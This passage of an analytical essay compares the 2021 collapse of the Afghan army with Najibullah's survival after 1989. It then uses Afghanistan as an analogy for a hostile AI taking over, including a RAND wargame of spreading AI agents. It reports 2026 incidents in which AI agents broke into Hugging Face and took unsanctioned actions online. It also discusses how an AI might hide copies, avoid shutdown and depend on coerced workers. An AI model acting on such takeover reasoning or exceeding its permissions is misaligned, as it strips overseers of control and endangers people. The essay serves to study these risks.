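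| Al-Qaeda and similar groups | The Taliban not to let them threaten the United States or its allies from Afghan soil, or train, recruit or raise money there |
| Peace talks | The Taliban to start talks with "Afghan sides" on 10 March 2020 |
| Ceasefire | An item on the agenda of those talks |

The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement between the United States and the Taliban. Washington issued a separate declaration with Kabul the same day, but the agreement with the Taliban set the timetable. It also committed the United States to work for the release of prisoners held by Kabul. President Ghani at first refused to free as many as the agreement called for, and talks between Kabul and the Taliban opened only in September, six months late. The agreement also referred to a "new post-settlement Afghan Islamic government", so the United States had signed a document that treated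 its client government as temporary.

The United States kept the right to judge whether the Taliban were meeting their counter-terrorism promises, according to PBS NewsHour's *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020). American officials called the withdrawal "conditions-based", but troops left largely on schedule, and only 2,500 remained by January 2021.

The Taliban had little reason to make concessions in the talks, because the Americans were leaving whether or not Afghans agreed on anything. Ghani had reason to stall until after the American election, in case a new president changed course. Afghan soldiers had to think about how they would manage without American support.

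### Biden's decision

The agreement gave Biden until 1 May 2021 to withdraw. In *Remarks by President Biden on the Way Forward in Afghanistan* (2021), delivered on 14 April, he announced that the final withdrawal would begin on 1 May and finish before 11 September. He later changed the end date to 31 August.

His main reason, as he later wrote in his memoir, was that the United States had long since achieved its goals. He called the reasons for staying "increasingly unclear". Terrorist groups had spread to Africa and elsewhere in Asia, so he thought it made little sense to keep thousands of troops in one country. He also wanted to concentrate on China and the pandemic.

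Biden said that he might not have negotiated the Doha agreement himself but that the government had given its word. He asked those who favoured waiting for better conditions what the conditions were, how long it would take to meet them and what that would cost, and said he had heard no good answers. He argued that American diplomacy had gained little leverage from troops in Afghanistan, whether there were 98,000 of them or a few thousand.

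The question about conditions is the strongest part of Biden's speech. His appeal to the agreement is weaker because he was already changing its withdrawal date and could have argued that the Taliban had not kept their side.

### Whether a small force could have stayed

NewsNation's *Biden says US war in Afghanistan will end August 31* reports that Biden overruled military leaders who wanted to keep troops in the country. General McKenzie later told Congress that he had recommended keeping 2,500 troops there. During the 2020 campaign, Biden had talked of leaving 1,500 to 2,000 to fight terrorism.

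Supporters of keeping a small force compared it to an insurance policy. It would have cost a fraction of what the surge had, and no American had died in combat in Afghanistan since February 2020. It could have kept aircraft and contractors working for the Afghan army, watched al-Qaeda and perhaps prevented a collapse. The United States has kept far larger garrisons in Germany and South Korea for decades.

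The administration replied that the deal had produced the recent calm. The Taliban had largely stopped attacking Americans because the Americans were leaving. According to Good Morning America (2021), the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, said the Taliban would have started shooting at Americans again after 1 May. The published agreement has no explicit clause protecting departing troops, so their safety rested on unpublished understandings and on the Taliban's interest in seeing them go. Biden argued in August that the real choice had been to leave or to escalate.

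This reply refutes the claim that 2,500 soldiers could have stayed indefinitely without losses, but it doesn't prove that the losses would have been high. Between 2015 and 2019, when the Taliban were free to attack American troops, fewer than 25 American service members died in Afghanistan each year. But the United States had about 8,000 to 14,000 troops there in those years, and in 2019 its aircraft dropped more bombs and missiles on the country than in any other year of that decade. Afghan soldiers were also doing most of the fighting and dying. By 2021 the Taliban were stronger, and a force of 2,500 would have needed either a return to heavy bombing or reinforcements as provinces began to fall.

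A small force could probably have delayed the Taliban's victory for a year or more with few American deaths, though Afghans would have suffered most of the other losses. Whether that was worth doing depends on the value of the delay. On 31 August, Biden asked his critics, "what is the vital national interest?" (Good Morning America). Someone who counted only terrorism against the United States could reasonably answer that there was none, though others could reasonably count Afghan girls' schooling or the American promise to protect the republic as well.

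### Failing will or failing to win

Mack explicitly assumes that the insurgents have survived the occupier's attempts to defeat them, and asks what follows. Even on his account, then, the occupier's loss of will cannot be the whole explanation. The garrison in South Korea also suggests this, because Americans have accepted it for some seventy years without much argument. Voters and leaders seem to tire of wars that show no result more than of long deployments.

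But when the occupiers left depended on how they judged the stakes, as well as on their failure to win. The war in Afghanistan was going badly in both 2009 and 2021. Obama sent more troops in 2009 because he thought the danger from al-Qaeda justified them, and Biden withdrew in 2021 because he thought the danger had passed. Gorbachev likewise inherited a stalemate that his predecessors had tolerated, but he gave more weight to the harm it was doing to his plans at home and abroad.

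From 2015 to 2020, the Taliban gained ground even though American deaths were low and Washington kept paying. More patience would have given the republic more time, but there is little reason to think from those years that another five would have produced a government able to survive alone.

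## Why the Afghan army collapsed in 2021 and Najibullah's did not in 1989

The Afghan republic fell on 15 August 2021, two weeks before the last American soldiers left Kabul. Najibullah's communist government survived for more than three years after the last Soviet soldiers left. Both governments depended on armies that a foreign patron had equipped and paid for.

### From May to August 2021

The republic's army, air force and police made up the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces (ANDSF). The table shows their losses from the start of the final American withdrawal. Much of the information comes from SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), the fullest official account so far.

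| Date in 2021 | Losses |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The Taliban held fewer than 80 of about 400 districts |
| May | Six army bases fell in Baghlan, where at least 200 soldiers surrendered; 26 more bases and outposts in other provinces gave up after private talks |
| 19 June | The Taliban controlled 134 of 407 districts and contested another 178 |
| 2 July | American forces left Bagram, their main air base |
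| Late July | The Taliban held about half the districts and attacked the airports at Kandahar and Herat |
| 6 August | Zaranj, in the south-west, became the first provincial capital to fall |
| 8 August | Five of the 34 capitals had fallen |
| 13 August | About half had fallen |
| 15 August | The Taliban entered Kabul and held every capital except Panjshir's |

The Taliban had been preparing their offensive since at least 2020, when they cut roads, isolated outposts and moved to the edges of several cities. In the summer of 2021 they concentrated first on the north, which had resisted them hardest in the 1990s. Haibatullah Alizai, the army's last chief, told SIGAR that he and his colleagues had expected Helmand to fall first and had sent reinforcements there.

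### How many soldiers the republic had

Estimates of the government's real strength differ enormously.

| Force in 2021 | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| ANDSF, authorised | 352,000 |
| ANDSF, on the rolls | About 300,000 |
| ANDSF, according to Atta Noor, a former governor of Balkh | 50,000 to 100,000 at most |
| ANDSF, according to Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister | 60,000 at most |
| Taliban, full-time fighters | About 60,000 to 100,000 |
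| Taliban, with part-time fighters and helpers | Perhaps 200,000 |

Payenda said at least 80 per cent of the names on the rolls were "ghosts", men who had deserted, died or never existed, while someone else collected their pay. If he was right, the government had no advantage in numbers.

The army probably had many more real soldiers than Payenda estimated, at least until the summer. SIGAR's auditors checked 175,195 records in the army's payroll system and found 8,109 duplicate or invalid identity numbers, less than 5 per cent. But the audit couldn't show whether soldiers were still at their posts, and the pandemic had stopped the Americans' spot checks. The police had far fewer officers than their payroll showed. Masoud Andarabi, a former interior minister, could find only 6,000 of 17,000 local police, and one official reportedly learned shortly before the collapse that 700 police were defending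 Kandahar city, not 14,000.

These men were also scattered across hundreds or thousands of checkpoints, so the Taliban could usually outnumber the defenders at any one. American officers had urged Afghan leaders for years to give up the most exposed posts. The leaders mostly refused because they feared that abandoning territory would make the government look weak and lead to further losses. That fear was reasonable, but keeping the posts only made sense if the army could supply and reinforce them.

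### Air strikes, aircraft and supplies

American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020. Nearly half of the 2020 strikes came before the Doha agreement, so the monthly average for the rest of that year was about 85, down from about 620 in 2019. General Sami Sadat, who commanded the army corps in Helmand, told SIGAR that 98 per cent of strikes had stopped overnight. Judging by the yearly figures, the cut was about 86 per cent.

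Afghan commanders had to work out the new rules for American air strikes by watching the battlefield. According to Sadat, aircraft would attack only Taliban who were shooting from within 150 metres of a checkpoint. Another senior official put the distance at 500 metres. Either way, the Taliban could stop firing, wait for the aircraft to leave for fuel, and start again. SIGAR couldn't confirm the rules because the Pentagon did not answer its questions or share the agreement's classified annexes. The reduction in bombing did help some Afghans. People in Taliban-held parts of Wardak told the journalist Andrew Quilty they were relieved that the bombing and night raids had ended.

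The Afghan air force was too small to fill the gap, and foreign contractors did most of its maintenance. American advisers had expected Afghans to maintain their Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters without help by 2019. But the United States was replacing the Mi-17s with American Black Hawks, partly because Russia had annexed Crimea, and as a result the air force was not expected to be self-sufficient until at least 2030.

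Three-quarters of the American-contracted mechanics left between April and June 2021. Alizai said mechanics in Afghanistan could repair a damaged Black Hawk within 24 hours, whereas later repairs in Dubai took weeks or months. Sadat estimated that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were soon out of action. The aircraft that still worked flew far beyond their safe hours. In June the air force carried out 491 strikes, or about 16 a day for the whole country.

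Many outposts also depended on helicopters for food and ammunition, because the Taliban controlled the roads. Contractors ran the computer system that tracked supplies, so several senior Afghan officials said they didn't know what was in their own depots. President Ghani centralised large contracts in 2015 after a $200 million fuel-theft scandal, but defence contracts then often took more than six months. Kabul once decided to heat the Helmand corps' posts with cheap coal instead of local wood. The coal went from the capital to the corps headquarters, and helicopters then had to carry it to the checkpoints.

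A woman from Jaghatu, in Ghazni province, told researchers that the local garrison had resisted for only an hour and a half. By then the Taliban had surrounded it for a week, its food and water had run out, and the soldiers were drinking rainwater.

### Pay and commanders

Many soldiers and police had also gone months without wages. Most had joined for the money, often to support a family. One former official said the Taliban offered forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis, about $60, to men who would go home.

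Ghani responded to defeats by changing commanders. By 2021 he had replaced more than half of the district police chiefs and almost all the army's corps commanders. In June, when the Taliban already held a third of the districts, he replaced his defence and interior ministers.

Timor Sharan, an Afghan political analyst, thinks the changes in the police did the most damage. In mid-2020, Ghani's national security adviser, Hamdullah Mohib, replaced about 100 district chiefs, mostly with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers from the special forces and intelligence service. Some of the old chiefs were corrupt, but they had local connections that the newcomers lacked, and these helped them raise men when the Taliban came. An earlier case supports Sharan's argument. After the police chief of Uruzgan died in an attack in 2015, Ghani rejected the elders' choice of successor, the dead man's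 brother. Nearly 200 security posts fell over the following months as police changed sides.

### Why Kabul did not prepare

SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) lists six causes. The first is that Kabul "failed to recognize that the United States would actually leave", according to Zan Times' *Six reasons why the Afghan government collapsed in 2021* (2022).

Ghani had some reason to doubt that the Americans would leave. American envoys described the Doha agreement as conditional on peace talks. A 2014 security agreement between Washington and Kabul was due to run until at least the end of 2024, unless one side gave two years' notice. American forces had helped to save Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018, after earlier plans for withdrawal. American generals also still wanted to stay.

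Ghani also seems not to have understood how much his army needed the Americans. According to an official close to him, when commanders said they were carrying out 95 per cent of operations independently, they meant only the fighting, but he thought they meant supply and intelligence too.

By spring 2021, Ghani's doubts were much harder to excuse. Andarabi said the Afghan intelligence service had warned the president five days before Biden's withdrawal announcement in April. Vice President Amrullah Saleh called the warning an American plot, and Ghani ignored it. Ghani did not announce a national security strategy until 26 July. On 1 August, five days before the first provincial capital fell, he promised to turn the situation around within six months.

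### Whether the army fought

On 16 August, Biden said the Afghan military had collapsed, "sometimes without trying to fight" (quoted in Task & Purpose). VOA went further and said the force had crumbled without "any significant resistance". Some provincial capitals did fall with little or no fighting.

Some 70,000 Afghan soldiers and police died in the war. In January 2019 Ghani said more than 45,000 had died since he took office in September 2014, or roughly 10,000 a year. The *New York Times* counted more than 700 deaths in June 2021, the most in any month since it began counting in 2018. A resident of Taloqan, in the north-east, said soldiers and local militias had held out there for 40 days without help from Kabul. The army corps in Helmand kept fighting for two days after Ghani fled the country.

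John Sopko, then head of SIGAR, said that Afghan soldiers and police "fought very hard to the end" but that their own government had abandoned them, according to NPR's *Why Afghanistan's forces fell immediately after the U.S. left* (2022). Sopko's account fits the war as a whole better than Biden's description, though he is too generous about some of the surrenders in August.

The air force's end shows how quickly willingness to fight could disappear. A squadron commander reached Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. The president left the next day, leaving no government to defend, and the crews flew to Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. According to Air University, pilots who flew abroad may have been keeping aircraft out of Taliban hands as well as saving their families and fellow fighters.

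### Surrender as a cascade

Soldiers who are willing to risk their lives to hold a province may still surrender if they believe the fight is already lost. The Taliban exploited this. After cutting off an outpost, they telephoned its commander or sent tribal elders to tell him that no help was coming, which was often true. They also falsely claimed that Washington had secretly agreed to give them the district. In Laghman province, elders negotiated with seven outposts for ten days, and at least 120 soldiers and police then handed over their weapons in return for safe passage.

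Some deals had been arranged before the fighting began. When police at Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, fired on the Taliban, the Taliban called through loudspeakers that the police commanders had already surrendered. Elsewhere, police accepted an offer and went home, and soldiers nearby fled because they thought the police had betrayed them.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of behaviour in 1978. In an invented example, each of ten garrisons surrenders once a certain number of others, its threshold, have done so. The first has a threshold of 0, so it surrenders whatever the others do. The second has a threshold of 1, the third has 2, and so on up to 9. When the first garrison surrenders, the second follows. Two have now surrendered, so the third does too, and so on until all ten have.

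If the second garrison's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others stay the same, the first garrison still surrenders, but every other garrison is waiting for at least two surrenders, so the collapse stops at one. The ten garrisons are almost as willing to surrender as before, with an average threshold of 4.6 instead of 4.5.

A shock that affects every garrison can restart the collapse. If bad news lowers each of the nine remaining thresholds by one, two garrisons need to see only one surrender. They follow the first garrison, and then all the others surrender too. The Doha agreement and the American departure from Bagram probably affected many Afghan garrisons in this way. Unpaid wages added to the effect, and Taliban posts on social media let distant units see each surrender.

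The model may also explain why forecasts were so poor. In June 2021, American intelligence analysts reportedly thought Kabul might fall as soon as six months after the Americans left. An analyst could count a garrison's men and weapons, but could hardly tell how many other surrenders would persuade its commander to give up. Real garrisons also depended on each other for supplies and reinforcements, so each surrender made it harder for the next garrison to hold out, whatever its men believed.

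The model assumes only that people prefer not to be on the losing side and that they watch what others do. It doesn't require any special culture, though Afghans do have a long history of changing sides. David Barno, a retired general who commanded American forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005, called the practice "a distinctive cultural trait".

### Najibullah's survival

The mujahideen attacked Jalalabad in early March 1989, less than three weeks after the last Soviet troops left. Pakistan's intelligence service pressed for the attack because it wanted a city where the resistance could install its own government. Several thousand fighters captured the army post at Samarkhel, east of the city, and reached the airfield.

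The resistance fighters then got stuck in front of minefields and bunkers while government aircraft bombed them. The government also fired hundreds of Soviet-supplied Scud missiles. The resistance parties coordinated badly and failed to keep the road from Kabul closed, so reinforcements reached the garrison. By July the army had retaken Samarkhel.

Jalalabad's defenders also had good reason not to surrender. Mujahideen had killed dozens of captured government soldiers near the Khyber Pass a few months earlier. In 2021 the Taliban usually let soldiers who surrendered go home, though they later hunted down some of them.

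After Jalalabad, Najibullah depended on Soviet aid, worth around $3 billion a year by American estimates. Trucks and aircraft brought flour, fuel, ammunition and new weapons. Soviet combat units had left, but a few hundred advisers and technicians remained. Najibullah used much of the money and weaponry to keep regional militias on his side. The most important was a mainly Uzbek force in the north under Abdul Rashid Dostum, which grew to perhaps 40,000 men.

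Najibullah's army was not especially loyal. In March 1990 the defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, tried to overthrow him with the help of Hekmatyar, the most heavily armed of the mujahideen leaders. Enough units stayed loyal to defeat the coup. A year later the mujahideen captured Khost, but the government kept Kabul and all the other large cities.

### The collapse of 1992

In September 1991, Washington and Moscow agreed to stop arming the two sides from 1 January 1992. The Soviet Union broke up in December. Kabul ran short of food and fuel, most of the air force stopped flying, and Najibullah could no longer pay the militias.

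In January Najibullah tried to put a Pashtun in command of the garrison at Hairatan, on the northern border, replacing a Tajik general, Abdul Momen. Momen refused to go, and Dostum supported him. In March they joined Massoud's allies and took Mazar-i-Sharif. Najibullah announced that he would resign under a United Nations plan, and garrisons began making their own deals with nearby mujahideen, often along ethnic lines. In mid-April he tried to fly out of Kabul, but Dostum's men stopped him at the airport.

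### Troops, money and belief in the patron

The two governments differed in several ways that affected how long they lasted.

| | Najibullah, 1989–92 | Ghani, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign combat troops | Gone by 15 February 1989 | Mostly gone by early July 2021 |
| Patron's support afterwards | Weapons, food, fuel and cash until about the end of 1991 | Money still promised, but most air strikes and mechanics gone |
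| Aircraft | Soviet types that Afghan crews had long used | A mixed fleet with many newer American types that needed foreign mechanics |
| Northern strongmen | Well armed and well paid | Distrusted, and short of weapons when they tried to raise men |
| Enemy | Rival parties, some of which fought each other | One movement with a single leadership |

Najibullah's survival shows that a client army could hold the main cities without foreign combat troops for as long as its patron kept supplying it. The republic's fall shows that a promise of money was not enough. Biden had asked Congress for $3.3 billion for the ANDSF for the following year, but that money would come too late for a garrison that had already run out of water.

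The effect of belief in the patron is harder to measure, because in both cases belief and supplies disappeared together. The convoys that fed Najibullah's soldiers also showed them that Moscow still supported them. Afghan officers said American forces left Bagram at night and cut off the electricity without telling the base's new commander. The Pentagon replied that senior Afghans knew about the move. Whichever account is right, soldiers drew their own conclusions about American support. But the republic still had large stocks of weapons in August, and garrisons surrendered before many of those stocks ran out, which suggests that belief had a separate effect.

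Barfield told SIGAR that Najibullah survived largely because he was a better leader than Ghani. He was certainly better at buying allies. Yet he was still in charge when his government collapsed less than four months after Soviet aid ended. The quarrel that began the collapse resembles one from May 2021, when Ghani rejected Dostum's candidate for governor of Faryab and appointed a Pashtun from the east, which led to violent protests. Najibullah's skill may have depended heavily on having aid to hand out.

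The comparison has limits. If Najibullah's opponents had been as united as the Taliban, he might have lost much sooner. The Soviet Union also shared a border with Afghanistan and could send supplies by truck. The United States would have needed Pakistan's permission to do the same.

### Who was to blame

SIGAR's *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022) called the decision by Presidents Trump and Biden to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse, as VOA reported.

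The case against Trump is that his deal demoralised Afghan soldiers, reduced their air support and led to the release of 5,000 Taliban prisoners, who could then return to the fighting. One former prisoner led the assault on Helmand's capital in July 2021. The case against Biden is that he withdrew abruptly, without a workable plan to maintain Afghan aircraft. Lisa Curtis, who worked on the region in Trump's White House, compared the withdrawal to "yanking the rug out from under the Afghans". But the Trump administration's agreement also required the contractors who maintained the aircraft to leave. Barno told SIGAR that the contractors could not have worked there safely without American troops, so Biden could not easily have kept them after the troops left.

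Many former Afghan officials blame Ghani for the collapse. Some were his rivals, and others had to defend how they had run their own commands or ministries. SIGAR relied heavily on their accounts because the Pentagon and State Department refused it access to their staff. Still, people who disagreed about much else described Ghani as isolated and distrustful of his generals, so that description is probably broadly right.

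Others blame the army's American designers for building a force that needed foreign mechanics and close air support. Barno said the army could not function without contractors. The Pentagon disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions.

The comparison with Najibullah makes the design of the republic's army look especially important, because his simpler forces needed far less foreign help to keep fighting. Changing that design would have taken years, so by 2021 it was too late. Trump and Biden withdrew support from an army they had good reason to know could not manage without it. Ghani probably could not have saved the republic after that, but better preparation might have let his government hold Kabul for some months and negotiate before the city fell.

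The Afghanistan War Commission may be able to settle some of the details. It now has access to messages that American negotiators exchanged with each other and with other parties to the Taliban talks between 2018 and 2021, as well as records of Biden's deliberations. These records could show what the United States and the Taliban agreed about air strikes and what Washington told Kabul. In August 2026 the commission was still waiting for the written military advice of General McKenzie and of General Austin Miller, the last commander of the NATO mission.

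The commission has also arranged 43 remote interviews with people still living in Afghanistan. Some are Afghan army veterans, who may be able to explain what soldiers in the outposts believed when the elders came to negotiate.

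## Whether an AI adversary would need to hold territory

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all needed Afghans for work such as guarding roads, collecting taxes and keeping enemies out. An AI adversary might need far less from people, or far more. The term here means an AI system, or many copies acting together, that pursues its own aims against human opposition and outside human control. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts from a similar premise and sets aside how AI systems might come to have such aims. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, a weak AI might obey people, one about as powerful as humanity might trade with them, and a sufficiently capable one might try to take control.

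No war against an AI adversary has happened, so any comparison with Afghanistan is an argument from analogy. The nearest events are several incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, though as far as anyone knows, none of the agents was trying to rule people. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to pass a cybersecurity test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says they also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, and Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* finds no irreversible loss of control in the case.

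### Three ways to end a war

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher John Wentworth distinguished three options for the victor in a war, though he warned that he was speculating outside his field. An enemy is a large group of people with different interests, so the victor has to work out how his demands will reach each of them. The victor can destroy the enemy's ability to fight, keep the enemy's institutions and have them enforce his terms, perhaps with his own people at the top, or break those institutions and impose a new order himself on each small group or even each person.

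| How the war ends | Afghan episode | Main difficulty | What an AI might want from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enemy can no longer fight | Defeat of the Taliban in 2001 | The causes of the war remain, and the Taliban were back in strength by about 2006 | Nobody able to shut it down |
| Existing leaders enforce the terms | Britain's settlement with Abdur Rahman in 1880 | The leaders need real authority and may change their minds | A steady supply of electricity, chips and repairs |
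| The victor imposes a new order | The republic of 2001–21 | Every district needs police, courts and officials | Nobody anywhere building a rival AI |

Wentworth thinks Western powers keep having to build new states because their enemies have no central leadership, or none that the victor is willing to keep. In Afghanistan, the need to build a new state was partly the result of an American choice. In December 2001 Taliban leaders discussed surrender terms with Karzai, but Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld publicly rejected any deal that would let Mullah Omar live in freedom.

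The last column of the table is speculative, and the same aim could lead to different outcomes. For example, an AI that wanted no rivals could try to monitor every computer in the world, or it could get governments to ban AI research and enforce the ban. The second approach would take much less work if the AI could rely on those governments.

### The same lead and different aims

The value of a technological lead depends on what the stronger side wants to do with it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that one AI project could gain a lead large enough to take over the world even if AI improved gradually. He also used a hypothetical case in which the Germany of 1939 is sent back to 1910, with a thirty-year lead over its neighbours.

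A reader objected that Germany's tanks would soon run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not supply them. The reader added that the United States had roughly the same lead in Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from the Soviet war, and still suffered a political defeat. The reader concluded that nobody can judge a side's capability separately from its goals. Both people in the exchange accepted the Afghan example but said they did not know what followed from it for AI. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that the original argument contained a big mistake, but the note does not mention Afghanistan.

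The American advantage was enough to take Kabul quickly but not to build a government that could survive on its own. An AI's advantage could likewise be enough for one aim and useless for another.

### An AI with no use for people

Afghanistan would be a poor guide to how an AI that had no use for people would fare. The Taliban could wear the Americans down because the Americans wanted millions of Afghans to accept a government. An adversary that wanted only land, minerals and energy would not need to persuade anyone. The Soviet army came closest to fighting this way when it emptied the countryside, but Moscow still wanted a friendly Afghan state at the end of the war.

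Some people doubt that a hostile AI could kill everyone. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* discusses an argument from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Forecasters pointed to the many people in remote and harsh places, some of whom could survive a nuclear or biological attack. An AI might not pursue them, since they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation.

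Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, reached a similar but more qualified view in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. It concluded that even the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, but it could not rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or deliberate heating of the climate. Any such attempt would be immensely difficult, because the AI would have to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running without human support after society collapsed.

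AISafety.info replies that survivors would still face the side effects of the AI's industry. An AI in control of the world could keep building power plants, factories and data centres until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI would not need to hurry once people had permanently lost control.

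These arguments are partly about different questions. The forecasters and Vermeer mostly ask whether an attack could kill everyone, while AISafety.info asks whether anyone could live for long beside an industry that never stopped growing. AISafety.info's argument depends on the AI having goals with no natural limit. The site also says that people might survive if the AI cared about them even a little, or if they stopped it partway through.

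The AI would not need to hold the remote places on either view. The Mughals left much of the Afghan hill country alone and still ruled Kabul. The hill peoples became far more dangerous once they had foreign weapons, but survivors of a worldwide catastrophe would have no foreign supplier.

### An AI that still needs people

An AI in 2026 could not ignore people, because people run everything that keeps it working. AI Impacts, a research group, argued in a post that an AI that killed everyone would also doom itself. The specialised chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Electricity would fail much sooner, because most data centres keep only enough diesel to run for a day or two without the grid.

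The AI could learn to do all this work before it attacked. But it would need practice to be sure of its skills, and people could detect an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its aims. A commenter complained that the AI Impacts post ignored obvious ways around some of these problems. That is fair, since a few chips could run on solar panels, for instance, but making new chips is far harder than keeping a few old ones running.

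Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, proposed a test for AI self-sufficiency in January 2026. AI would be self-sufficient if, after every human died, AI systems with their robots, power plants and factories could keep copying themselves indefinitely. Cotra wrote that AI systems at the time clearly lacked the abilities this would take.

Nobody has measured precisely how much AI systems depend on human workers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining the AI systems now running takes tens of millions of people. That is roughly the population of Afghanistan, but spread across the world. The workers include miners, power engineers, and technicians who climb poles or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables. They in turn depend on farmers, doctors and drivers, so it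 is hard to say where the AI supply chain ends.

Chip factories may be the hardest part to replace. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies can profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

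They also disagree about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is their software, while Lee also points to poor hands, short battery life and the cost of repairs. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years and thinks fifty is a better guess. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that robots could build the necessary industry in about a year, but even it says that this industry would have to grow to the size of the world economy and would be difficult to hide. A year also looks far too short, since a single advanced chip factory usually takes longer to build.

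Until then, an AI would have to keep tens of millions of people working, but it would not necessarily have to occupy their countries. These people already work for wages under companies and governments that keep order, so an AI would have good reason to leave those institutions alone. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

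But people who knew they were supplying an enemy could refuse. Technicians could stop repairing an AI's power supply without defeating the AI, just as the Ghilzais closed the British garrison's road to India without defeating the garrison. This leverage would shrink as robots took over more of the work. Cotra points out that once an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might manage with those it had coerced or who wanted to help.

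### The AI as the insurgent

A hostile AI might begin more like the Taliban in 2002, too weak to win openly and trying to survive until it was stronger. It could spread copies of itself across many computers, and governments would have to find them. In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a research prototype of a virus that uses AI models to spread and to keep itself running on the computers it infects. A government that cleared most of a network but missed one copy might have to clear it again, as the Soviet army did in the Panjshir.

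In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise based on this idea. They ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, the participants played senior US officials advising the president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world, were taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

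The participants' preferred response in the first turn depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

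Participants saw these responses as mutually exclusive. A wrong guess about who was responsible could start a conflict with the country whose help they most needed. That would be a far more dangerous version of the mistake American analysts made in Takhar, when they attached the wrong name to a phone. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better defending critical infrastructure.

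The Hugging Face case suggests the week's delay was realistic. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. An AI agent's uninstructed actions can look much the same from outside as an attack directed by an adversary. Three US agencies published voluntary guidance in October that distinguishes between the two, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

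In all four runs, participants knew the AI was responsible and wanted to attack it, but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, since it would need help from the companies that made and ran them. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous devices themselves, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment the country needed. Much of the damage from such measures would fall on people the government was trying to protect, as happens when an occupier bombs a village to reach a few insurgents.

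The exercise cannot show how likely any of this is. Smith and colleagues wrote the AI's spread into the scenario, so the participants' pessimism about stopping it partly reflects that premise. The findings on attribution are more useful, because participants had to choose a response before they knew who or what was responsible.

The comparison with insurgents is also limited by what an AI needs to run. A Taliban fighter could hide a rifle and eat at a neighbour's house, whereas the most capable AI models need racks of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to conceal. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers, but an AI that hid on them would probably be less capable and would still depend on the owners to keep the computers on.

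## Which of the occupiers' limits an AI adversary would share

An AI adversary that had no use for people, or that could pay existing governments for what it needed, would avoid most of the trouble the occupiers had in Afghanistan. But if it needed people to obey, perhaps by running its power stations or by not building a rival AI, and their governments would not make them, it would have to hold territory. The limits that defeated Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States would then start to matter.

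### Numbers

The usual rule of thumb, which rests on a few past campaigns, is 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For the world's 8.2 billion people, that comes to 164 million. The world's armed forces have 20 to 30 million members. Soldiers also need time at home, so an army that deployed a third of its people at a time, as in Quinlivan's example, would need almost 500 million.

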